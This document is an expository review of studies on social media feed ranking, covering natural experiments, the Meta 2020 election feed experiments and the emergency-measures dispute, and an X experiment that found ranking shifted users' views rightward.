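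The network had been gaining an average of 314 friendships a day. At the launch, this rose by between 201 and 319, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to days further from the launch. Each new friendship also completed more triangles, which are groups of three people who are all friends with one another. The average was about 6.0 before the launch, and the launch added 3.9, an increase of 64%. The feature therefore accounted for about 39% of the triangles that each new friendship completed just after the launch. Anyone who studied the network that April without knowing about the launch could have taken all of these triangles as evidence of how people choose friends.

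The long-run effect may have been smaller. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which found that 60% of the additional friendships were between people who could have connected more than six months earlier. The feature seems to have been working through a backlog that would eventually run out. Some of these people presumably knew each other already, in which case Facebook was recording old friendships more completely, not creating new ones. The jump in recorded friendships is real either way, but it is less clear whether people's social lives changed.

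Malik and Pfeffer's other example is an unexplained jump in Netflix users' film ratings. Around 12 March 2004, the average rose by about 0.12 points, from roughly 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. People who had been rating films before that date also gave higher ratings, so an influx of new users can't be the whole reason. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won Netflix's prize for predicting ratings, guessed that the company had reworded the labels on its scale, for instance from "superb movie" to "loved it". Malik and Pfeffer found no public record of a change, and Netflix didn't reply to their enquiry. A researcher who compared only yearly averages might have concluded that films were getting better.

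### What these comparisons assume

A before-and-after comparison is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued without the change and nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. Researchers also need the right date for the change. Companies often release a feature gradually, which turns a jump in the data into a slope that is easy to mistake for an ordinary trend. Even for the Facebook launch, Malik and Pfeffer's test detected a break on seven consecutive days, beginning two days before the official date.

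Errors can be large when a change to the feed coincides with a change in users' behaviour. Suppose a company cuts the exposure of news posts by 20% on the first day of a holiday, when users also react to 25% fewer of the posts they see. Average reactions to a news post fall from 1,000 to 600, and a researcher who compares reactions before and after the change would attribute the whole 40% drop to the feed.

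A comparison group can correct for the holiday. If the redesign did not apply to sports posts, their reactions fall from 1,000 to 750 because of the holiday. News posts kept 60% of their reactions and sports posts kept 75%, and 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8, which gives the correct drop of 20%. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the redesign (the parallel trends assumption). If the redesign had instead coincided with the end of an election campaign, people might have lost interest in news but not in sport, and the comparison would not have corrected for that.

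Platforms often change several things at once. In February 2021 Facebook began testing a reduction in political content on small groups of users in four countries. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that when the company extended the test to four more countries, it also changed how it ranked political posts, no longer looking only at how likely someone was to comment or share. A break in the data at that point could come from either decision. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses a 2018 Facebook update to study what happens to news when people's networks become more alike. The same update also favoured friends' posts over those from pages, which include news publishers. A raw comparison would mix the two effects, and Shaw measures the influence of echo chambers with a model of why people share articles.

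Longer study periods make the problem worse. *Changes in Political Content Engagement on Facebook*, a post on the blog Snurb (2026), summarises Bruna Paroni's comparison of engagement around Brazil's 2018 and 2022 presidential elections. Between the two elections, Facebook demoted news, introduced emergency measures after the 2020 US election and reduced political content. Any difference in engagement could reflect these decisions as well as a change in Brazilian voters.

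Comparing different kinds of article from the same publisher can help narrow down the causes. *The News Feed is not a Black Box* (McNally and Bastos, 2025) does this using a million *Guardian* articles from 2011 to 2020 and a timeline of changes to Facebook's ranking. The changes had a significant effect on engagement with hard news, and a smaller effect on opinion, lifestyle, sport and the arts. A general rise or fall in the newspaper's popularity wouldn't produce that pattern, but a busy period for world events could, since it would also affect hard news the most.

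### The fall in reactions to news on Facebook

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, combined several of these methods. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they used about 400,000 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of the NFL, Netflix and Walmart. Facebook extended its reduction of political content to all users in July 2022, tightened it in April 2023 and announced its end in January 2025.

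Talaga and colleagues first used a statistical procedure to find dates when the pattern of reactions changed. They found 11, which divided the nine years into 12 periods. They then estimated the average reactions to a typical outlet's post in each period, so that very large outlets such as Fox News wouldn't dominate the result. Between the period that ended in March 2021 and the one that began in mid-2023, the average fell by 78%, from about 2,400 to 520. Over roughly the same time, reactions per post on the non-news pages rose by 78%, from about 4,400 to 7,900.

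To a researcher who had only the reactions to news and used them to measure public interest, Americans would seem to have lost nearly four-fifths of their interest in news in about three years, then regained a good part of it in the winter of 2024–25, when reactions nearly doubled. Because reactions to the least reliable outlets had fallen furthest, by 86%, the researcher might also conclude that the public had become more discerning.

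Other evidence makes this reading implausible. The news organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate. Visits to a subset of their websites didn't fall in parallel, and surveys found that interest in news fell by only 7–10%. The share of Americans who said they used Facebook for news rose from 28% in 2021 to 32% in 2025. These are imperfect measures of interest, but none of them followed the same pattern as the reactions.

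The fall is harder to attribute to particular decisions at Facebook. Talaga and colleagues counted 399 announced changes to the platform in this period, or roughly one every eight days, so almost any break in the data will fall close to an announcement. They date one of the two sharpest drops to April 2022 and link it to a policy expansion that Facebook announced on 24 May. But by their own estimate, the latest plausible date for the drop was 22 May, two days before the announcement. Facebook may have begun the expansion before announcing it, and Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when it introduced each change. The lasting gap between news and non-news is better evidence than the date of any single drop.

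Talaga and colleagues argue that the rebound in early 2025 makes a shrinking audience or growing avoidance of news unlikely as explanations for the earlier fall. But the same weeks included Donald Trump's return to office, which weakens this argument because, as they note elsewhere, big political events bring more reactions to news. The rebound could also be due to chance, since the increase relative to the non-news pages was 74%, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 266% increase.

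The comparison group also has problems. A test found no significant difference between the trends of news and non-news pages before 2021, but there were so few non-news pages that it could have missed a large one. The groups also interfere with each other, because their posts compete for places in the feed. If a feed has 100 places, 30 for news and 70 for everything else, and Facebook cuts news to 10, everything else gets 90. With no change in users' tastes, reactions to news fall by 67% and reactions to the rest rise by 29%, so a difference-in-differences calculation gives a 74% fall for news. Talaga and colleagues' calculation gives a fall of 88%. That figure is too high if sports leagues and streaming services took over places that news had lost.

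### What reactions leave out

These estimates all measure reactions, but the study's conclusion is about visibility. A drop in reactions to 22% of the old level could mean that 22% as many people saw each post and were as likely to react as before. It could also mean that the audience halved and viewers were 56% less likely to react, since 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22. The second case could happen if Facebook began showing news to people who cared less about it.

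Talaga and colleagues had view counts for only some of the posts. Among those, views and reactions had a correlation of 0.79, which they take as grounds for using reactions as a proxy for views. The correlation shows that widely seen posts tend to get more reactions, but a comparison over time needs the number of views per reaction to have stayed the same from 2016 to 2025, and the correlation doesn't show that.

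In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) found that the number of extra views associated with each extra share of a news link fell between 2017 and 2020. They used a Meta dataset that records how many people saw a link in their feed as well as how many shared it. They analysed 130,448 widely shared news links in the United States, holding constant clicks, the audience's partisanship and how well the source met journalistic standards. Each extra share was associated with 70.8 extra views in the last quarter of 2017 and 45.6 in the third quarter of 2020. Someone who used the 2017 ratio to convert extra shares into views in 2020 would have overestimated those views by 55%.

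Giglietto and Marino attribute these swings to deliberate intervention by Facebook, arguing that the structure of people's networks should change only slowly. That is a reasonable argument against network changes as the cause, but the pandemic and the election campaign also changed what people wanted to read and share. And the low point came in July to September 2020, before the November election, around which Facebook introduced its best-known emergency changes.

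The most likely explanation for the later fall in reactions to news is still that Facebook showed people much less of it. The company said it would, and the gap between news and other pages is very large. But the records can't show how much less news people saw, which people stopped seeing it, or whether they knew less as a result.

### Comparing two feeds at the same moment

Researchers can keep changes over time from distorting a comparison of ranked and chronological feeds by recording both for the same person at the same moment. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the Milli data to see which accounts gained from ranking. The data record which posts each feed contained, so researchers don't have to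 infer visibility from reactions.

The original sample leaned heavily left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched each of its 188 right-leaning users with a similar left-leaning one. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts generally reached more people in the ranked feed, while left-leaning accounts and news organisations tended to reach fewer. The Associated Press, for example, reached 40 fewer people.

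Efstratiou and colleagues examined 2,667 accounts and found that right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones after controlling for Musk's interactions with them, the share of their posts that stirred up conflict, verification and other aspects of posting style. The larger gains of right-leaning accounts are therefore not enough to show that the ranker favoured the right. Accounts gained more if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them, and if more of their posts stirred up conflict. Both were more common among right-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 of them, about twice as many as would be expected if he had paid no attention to politics.

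Even after this adjustment, left-leaning accounts lost visibility compared with neutral ones, so politics may still have made a difference. The adjustment also doesn't remove the advantage that users of the ranked feed saw. If Musk's attention raised an account's visibility and mostly went to the right, it was one of the ways the right gained. Musk may also have replied to some accounts because they were already doing well in the ranked feed. The measure of conflict is rough too. A language model labelled the posts, and the team checked its labels against only 200 posts, which one team member had annotated.

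Efstratiou and colleagues say their findings are not necessarily causal, because the ranked feed also reflects users' past likes and follows. They also warn that the results may not apply to Twitter before Musk bought it or after it became X. All the feeds date from 17 days in February 2023, and Twitter published its ranking code only at the end of March.

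## Experiments run with the platform

Researchers who work with a platform can test causes by experiment instead of inferring them from records, because the platform can choose at random who gets which feed. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this with a group of outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Their feed experiments greatly changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Researchers have argued since then about how far those results apply to other times, and whether work done on a company's terms can be independent.

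### Who designed, ran and paid for the studies

A supplement to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study began. In early 2020, researchers at Meta approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics get access to the company's data. Two of its committee chairs, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, assembled a team of 17 academics, including themselves, and Meta had no say in whom they picked.

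The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together. Meta recruited most of the participants, changed their feeds and collected the data on what they saw and did. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff did much of the initial analysis. The academics reviewed the code, inspected results through screen sharing and, where possible, repeated the analyses on a secure Meta system that held no identifying information. They then wrote the papers, with comments from Meta's researchers.

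Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, but did not pay the academics for taking part. Other funders, including the Knight and Hewlett foundations, paid for research assistants and time off teaching, according to the acknowledgements of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later experiment from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026). However, nine of the 17 academics declared that they had received research grants from Meta, one had done paid consulting for it, and one owned its shares.

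Meta and the academics agreed on safeguards. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. For each paper, one or more named academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. Meta publicly promised not to block a paper because of its findings, and could request changes only to protect private or confidential information or to meet its legal obligations. For the 2024 paper, it asked for corrections to two passages, one describing its data on users' race and the other explaining how many "strikes" for misinformation led to a penalty. The project also appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who could attend meetings, read documents and publish his own assessment.

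These rules let the academics decide how to analyse and report a study once they had a plan for it. They had less control over which studies were possible, because Meta reviewed every proposal for legal, privacy and feasibility problems. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the academics' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous, transparent and "path-breaking".

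### Three changes to the feed

Three of the experiments changed people's Facebook feeds for about three months around the election, and one of them also covered Instagram. Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of their feeds. Few people accepted. Iyer reports that 14.6 million users saw the invitation for the reshare experiment and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Those who joined used Facebook more than most people do, so the researchers weighted the survey results to match the wider population of users. Participants answered surveys before and during the experiment, and Meta recorded what appeared in their feeds.

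*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some users a chronological feed and left the others with the ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) removed every post that had reached the feed through a reshare.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), Facebook pushed down all posts from sources on treated users' own political side, including posts about holidays or recipes. It used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people's feeds nearly empty. An internal Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the team counted anyone above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Groups and Pages (the public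 profiles of organisations and celebrities) got the average score of their audience. A source counted as liberal at 0.4 or below and as conservative at 0.6 or above. The final sample was 23,377 people.

| | Ranked feed (control) | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
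| Content from untrustworthy sources | – | up by more than two-thirds | down | down by about 28% |
| Significant change in polarisation | – | none | none | none |

The chronological feed had the most mixed effects. Untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds on Facebook, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer reports that they shifted some of that time to other apps, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. If so, the treatment partly moved people from one company's ranked feed to another's, which makes it a poor approximation of life without ranking.

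Removing reshares cut the amount of political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. It also reduced clicks on partisan news. Participants knew less about recent events, though Guess and colleagues were unsure whether this would hold for all users. A policy that removed reshares to stop misinformation could therefore also leave people less informed.

In the like-minded experiment, the average treated user saw 92 posts a day from their own side, compared with 143 in the control group. Posts from neutral sources replaced more of the missing posts than those from opposing sources did. Total reactions to like-minded posts fell, but people became more likely to react to each one they saw.

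### What the missing effect on attitudes means

A finding of no significant effect can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on all eight of their main outcomes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. For example, if people rated each party from 0 to 100, and the gap between their two ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would rule out a change of 3.6 points or more in the average gap. The team also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less digital literacy, and found no significant effects.

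People were randomly assigned to feeds, so the surveys measured the results of an experiment. Random assignment answers the media scholar Marco Bastos's objection, in AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?*, that surveys over a short period can hardly establish causes. His doubt that people would report large changes in their politics after three months is more convincing.

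The treatment was likely to have small effects because it changed only a small part of the political information participants came across. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. If that share applied to the like-minded posts in the experiment, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day from a participant's feed. The true number was probably higher, because participants saw somewhat more politics than the average user, but they were also watching television and talking to friends during a bitter election campaign.

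Nyhan and colleagues also note that their experiment couldn't undo the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. They reduced like-minded content because they thought it would be unethical to increase it, but an increase might raise polarisation more than a reduction lowers it. On 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, a server problem briefly let more like-minded posts through to the treated group.

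The project's most recent result follows the same pattern. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced participants' exposure to content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among participants who had previously seen a lot of this content. This is good evidence that seeing less of it in one's own feed for a few months makes little difference. Because of interference, the experiments can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. For instance, Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed study leaves out how ranking affects what people choose to post.

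### The 63 emergency changes

The control group was supposed to have Facebook's normal feed, but Meta changed that feed during the experiment. The company had prepared "break-glass" measures for emergencies around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, write that Meta made 63 such changes to the ranked feed during the chronological-feed experiment (24 September to 23 December 2020). These temporary changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues hadn't mentioned them in their paper.

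The paper had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The table shows the same result as a rise of more than two-thirds from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues suspected that the emergency measures caused part of this difference, though a reader could easily take it to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

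To check, they used another Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to news sites. They classified more than a thousand outlets using factuality ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and compared them over a year. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% and stayed low until early March 2021.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the original result. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. Suppose the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, and ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% instead of the published 41%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election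 day, 3 November. If the 24% drop applied only to those days, the corrected reduction is about 32%.

Neither corrected figure is a proper estimate, because the two studies measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to outlets with poor ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with at least two reports of misinformation against them. Bagchi and colleagues list this difference among their caveats, though they got similar results with ratings from another company, NewsGuard. They also note that the period of the drop doesn't exactly match that of the experiment. If the election brought a surge of false stories, the measures may have had a larger effect than 24%, because they would have been counteracting that surge.

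It is also unclear how the measures worked. González-Bailón and colleagues pieced together a timeline from public sources, which shows a period of intense intervention from 9 October to 10 December, about two-thirds of the experiment. As far as they could tell, the ranking system didn't change much, and the measures were mostly one-off moderation decisions. This matters for the dispute because deleting a false post removes it from both feeds and barely changes the comparison between them. Demoting the post makes it less visible in the ranked feed but presumably doesn't change its place in the chronological one. The academics asked Meta for more details and didn't get them.

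González-Bailón and colleagues counted Facebook posts that users had reshared at least 100 times. Between July and December 2020, the number of these posts fell by about 30%, while the number of them that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90%. The decline started well before 9 October, so the known emergency measures can't explain all of it, and the team suspects that Facebook made other, undocumented changes.

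Guess and his co-authors replied to Bagchi and colleagues that the emergency changes may limit how general their results are, but don't make them invalid. They are right if "valid" means internally valid. Users were randomly assigned to the chronological feed, so the experiment correctly measured the effect of replacing the feed that Facebook was running at the time. Similarly, if hospitals improved their standard care halfway through a medical trial, the trial would still correctly measure the new drug's effect compared with the care that patients received.

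Bagchi and colleagues are right about temporal validity. The 40.9% is an average over several versions of the ranked feed, at least some of which Meta had designed for an emergency and later withdrew. It isn't a good estimate for an ordinary month, which is what most people who cited the study wanted. Guess and colleagues encouraged people to treat it as one when they concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarisation. That claim is about ranking in general, and supporting it requires much more than a correct comparison from one autumn.

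The finding on attitudes has the same limit. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, the control group was calmer than normal, and a comparison with the usual feed might have shown that ranking polarises people. The 70% cut in untrustworthy content had no measurable effect, which suggests this kind of content wasn't decisive, but that experiment ran during the same election, so it can't show what a normal feed would have done. The identical control figures in the table suggest that the three feed experiments shared a control group, in which case the problem affects all of them.

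Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had to register their plans in advance, while the company didn't have to register changes to the system under study. A platform that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for a few months and take the credit. Bagchi and colleagues raise this as a possibility and don't accuse Meta of doing it. A dated public record of major ranking changes would let readers check whether the feed had changed during a study.

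### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Bagchi and colleagues say the episode vividly demonstrates a problem that the political scientist Kevin Munger described in a 2019 paper, *The limited value of non-replicable field experiments in contexts with low temporal validity*. Repeating an experiment is the usual way to find out whether its result still holds. But a platform's system may change before anyone can repeat the experiment, and an experiment like Meta's also needs the company's consent.

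When the first of the Meta studies came out in July 2023, Munger applied this to them in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*. He trusts the researchers and considers the experiment about as good as anyone could hope for, but he points out that it was already 32 months old and that TikTok had meanwhile changed how social media works. In 2020 a Facebook feed contained only advertisements and posts from friends, groups and accounts that the user followed. González-Bailón and Lazer note in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that Facebook has since added posts that its algorithm picks from elsewhere. Switching to a chronological feed in 2020 changed the order of posts and therefore which ones people reached, but the same switch today would also remove the posts picked from elsewhere.

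Munger also raises an objection that would apply even if the platform had not changed. He thinks the largest effects of social media come from the way audiences reward the people who produce content, and an experiment on individual users changes neither those rewards nor the platform's past. He therefore rejects the idea that platforms should be presumed harmless until an experiment proves otherwise.

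The Meta experiments still have some value today. They tested several very different changes to the feed. Attitudes didn't respond to any of them, and it would be odd if the reasons were unrelated. A plausible common explanation is that people's political views are hard to shift within a few months, which is probably still true. But the agreement between the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all took place during one unusual election in one country and so can't count as replications at different times. A later experiment on X, described in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, did find effects on political attitudes.

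### Counting websites or single links

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), another study from the project, led to an argument about measurement. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues followed political news links across 208 million American users to find out whether liberals and conservatives saw different news, and whether ranking widened the difference. For each link, they compared the people whose feeds could have shown it with the people who saw it. They concluded that ranking increased segregation.

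They did this for single links and also for whole domains, meaning all the links to one website. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose one YouTube video has 90 liberal viewers and 10 conservative ones, and another has the reverse. Counted by domain, YouTube has an audience of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, so segregation is zero. Counted by link, the average conservative is in an audience that is 82% conservative, and the average liberal is in one that is 18% conservative. The segregation index is the difference, 64 points.

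Now suppose that ranking moves half of this viewing from YouTube to two partisan news sites, whose audiences split 90 to 10 in the same way. Segregation rises from zero to 32 points when measured by domain, but stays at 64 when measured by link. People are no more separated than before, but half of their viewing is now on sites whose domain names reveal the separation.

Solomon Messing, then at New York University, raised this problem in a letter to *Science*, which appears with the team's response in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* He pointed out that the increase appeared in the domain figures, while the link figures for the whole sample showed no meaningful difference before and after ranking. He added that the chronological-feed experiment found that ranking *reduced* exposure to like-minded political content.

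González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hides changes in opposite directions. Even when they counted links, ranking increased segregation in what individual users and Pages posted but greatly reduced it in what groups posted. It also increased segregation among people with a strong interest in politics. A different measure, of how far audiences cluster at the two political extremes, rose whether they counted links or domains. They also argued that an experiment on about 23,000 people wasn't designed to measure patterns across the whole platform.

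Messing's argument about the overall claim is stronger. The original paper warned that counting domains understates segregation, and a site like YouTube has no single political slant. González-Bailón and Lazer are right that ranking can have effects even when there is no overall difference, since it seems to have separated people in some parts of Facebook and mixed them in others. Both sides accept that Facebook's recommendations of friends, Pages and groups may have separated people before ranking began.

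### Who controlled the research

The dispute about independence returned in 2025, when Krause, Freiling and Scheufele argued in *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters* that platforms stop researchers from producing reliable data, citing research on echo chambers and filter bubbles as an example. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer objected to their claims that researchers in recent studies had given industry partners "control over the coding of variables" and that platforms invested in such work to absolve themselves of responsibility. They agreed, and said they had long argued, that companies have too much power over access to data.

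*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* maintains the criticism. It argues that other researchers can't properly replicate academics' findings when those findings rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. It also objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which it describes as changes Meta made to reduce polarisation during data collection.

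In the like-minded experiment, Facebook used its own classifier to label who was conservative, and those labels determined which posts it pushed down. Other company classifiers labelled posts as political or uncivil. The academics chose how to use these labels, and compared the political scores with participants' self-reported ideology and party. They still depended on labels that only Meta could produce, though "control" is too strong a word for this arrangement. Outsiders can apply to re-analyse the project's de-identified data, which lets them check the calculations but not rebuild the classifier.

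Errors in those labels would probably have weakened the results without reversing them. Suppose the classifier put 10% of participants on the wrong side. Facebook would then have hidden posts from those participants' opponents instead of their allies. If this had the opposite effect on them, the experiment would measure 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the true effect, so a large change in attitudes would still be visible.

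The complaint about the emergency measures is harder to answer. The 2024 paper discussed them at length, but it came out more than a year after the first results had made headlines. There is no sign that Meta broke its promise not to interfere with findings. But the safeguards, which gave the academics the final say over what they wrote, did not give them a right to know what else the company was doing to the feed.

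## Experiments run without the platform's cooperation

Researchers outside a company can't change its ranker, but they have three ways to randomly assign which feed a person sees.

In the simplest design, researchers pay people to use one of the settings a platform already offers, such as X's ranked For You feed or its chronological Following feed. This tests the company's real ranker on whatever device people normally use. But researchers can only compare settings the company provides, and they rely on participants to stick to the assigned one.

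Researchers can also alter the feed in the browser. Participants install an extension, a small program that can reorder, remove or add posts before they appear on the screen. This lets researchers test rankings that no company has tried, but only on computers, and most social media use happens on phones.

Researchers can also build the whole feed on an open network. On Bluesky, which resembles X, anyone can create a feed and offer it to other users. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes one that collects scientific posts from each user's network and has over 1,000 daily users. Researchers who build such a feed know exactly how it ranks posts. But Bluesky is much smaller than X or Facebook, and the researchers' ranking algorithm may behave differently from the ones those platforms use.

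### Turning X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used X's own setting for choosing between a ranked and a chronological feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, it randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and they could earn $2.50 by staying on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. A total of 4,965 people completed both surveys.

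Beforehand, 76% of them had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The random assignment ignored this, so about half of each group had to switch. That allowed two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning ranking on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed gives the effect of turning it off. Without its control variables, the model is

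$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 C_i R_i + \beta_2 (1-C_i)(1-R_i) + \beta_3 (1-C_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $C_i$ is 1 if that person started on the chronological feed and 0 otherwise, and $R_i$ is 1 if the experiment gave them the ranked feed and 0 otherwise. $\beta_1$ is the effect of turning ranking on and $\beta_2$ the effect of turning it off. $\beta_3$ is the difference between people who stayed on the ranked feed and people who stayed on the chronological one. If turning ranking off simply undid the effect of turning it on, $\beta_2$ would equal $-\beta_1$.

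The averages look nothing like that:

| | Stayed chronological | Ranking turned on | Stayed ranked | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

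People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on all three political questions. After seven weeks, their answers were close to those of people who had been on that feed all along. People who left the ranked feed hardly changed their answers.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Turning ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning ranking off moved it 0.02 to the right, which could easily be chance. The p-value for this second estimate implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would be −0.12, which is far outside that interval. Even −0.04, the smallest reversal consistent with the first interval, is just outside it.

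Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in views, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample is too small to test this difference reliably.

### Why turning ranking off doesn't undo it

To see what the ranker changed, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the ranked ones. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%.

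For You includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so it can introduce people to new ones. The team collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Participants for whom the experiment turned ranking on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their Following feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning ranking off for others had no detectable effect on the kinds of accounts they followed.

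To illustrate how this could produce the asymmetry, suppose ranking moves people's views by 0.02 through the posts it picks and by 0.10 through the accounts they start to follow. Turning ranking on would move views by 0.12. Turning it off would remove its picks but leave the followed accounts, so views would move back by only 0.02, which this experiment couldn't have detected. An effect that persists after its cause is removed is called hysteresis.

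This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers never turned ranking on for someone and then off again. They also didn't randomize which accounts people followed, so some people may have followed conservative activists because their views had already moved. A stronger test would turn ranking on for several weeks, turn it off, and ask a random half of the participants to unfollow the accounts they had added.

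The asymmetry changes how to read Meta's chronological-feed experiment, which found no effect on political attitudes. The experiment turned ranking off for people who had used a ranked feed for years. Ranking could have influenced them earlier, although the result isn't evidence that it did. The mechanism on X also may not apply well to Facebook. In 2020, Facebook didn't yet add posts from outside users' networks to the feed, so its ranker had fewer chances to introduce people to strangers.

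Experiments that pay people to leave a platform also cut them off from the accounts they follow, so they ought to have larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues point to two such experiments on Facebook. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. The other, in 2020, reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

### How far the result on X reaches

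The effect of turning ranking on was measured only in people who had actively chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, the results held. But they had no measure of traits such as a wish for control, which could lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one. The other three-quarters of users may have reacted less, or more, when they first encountered ranking, and it is too late to find out. The people who had chosen the chronological feed weren't necessarily new to ranking either, since Twitter had introduced it in 2016.

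Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension showed that 89% of those who ran it were on the right feed. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed, so lapses would normally make the effect look smaller.

About 22% of participants dropped out before the second survey, at almost the same rate on both feeds. Those who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who could stay. The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left (a method called Lee bounds) and concluded that dropout didn't explain them. They could do less about participants knowing which feed they were using, though participants didn't know the hypotheses.

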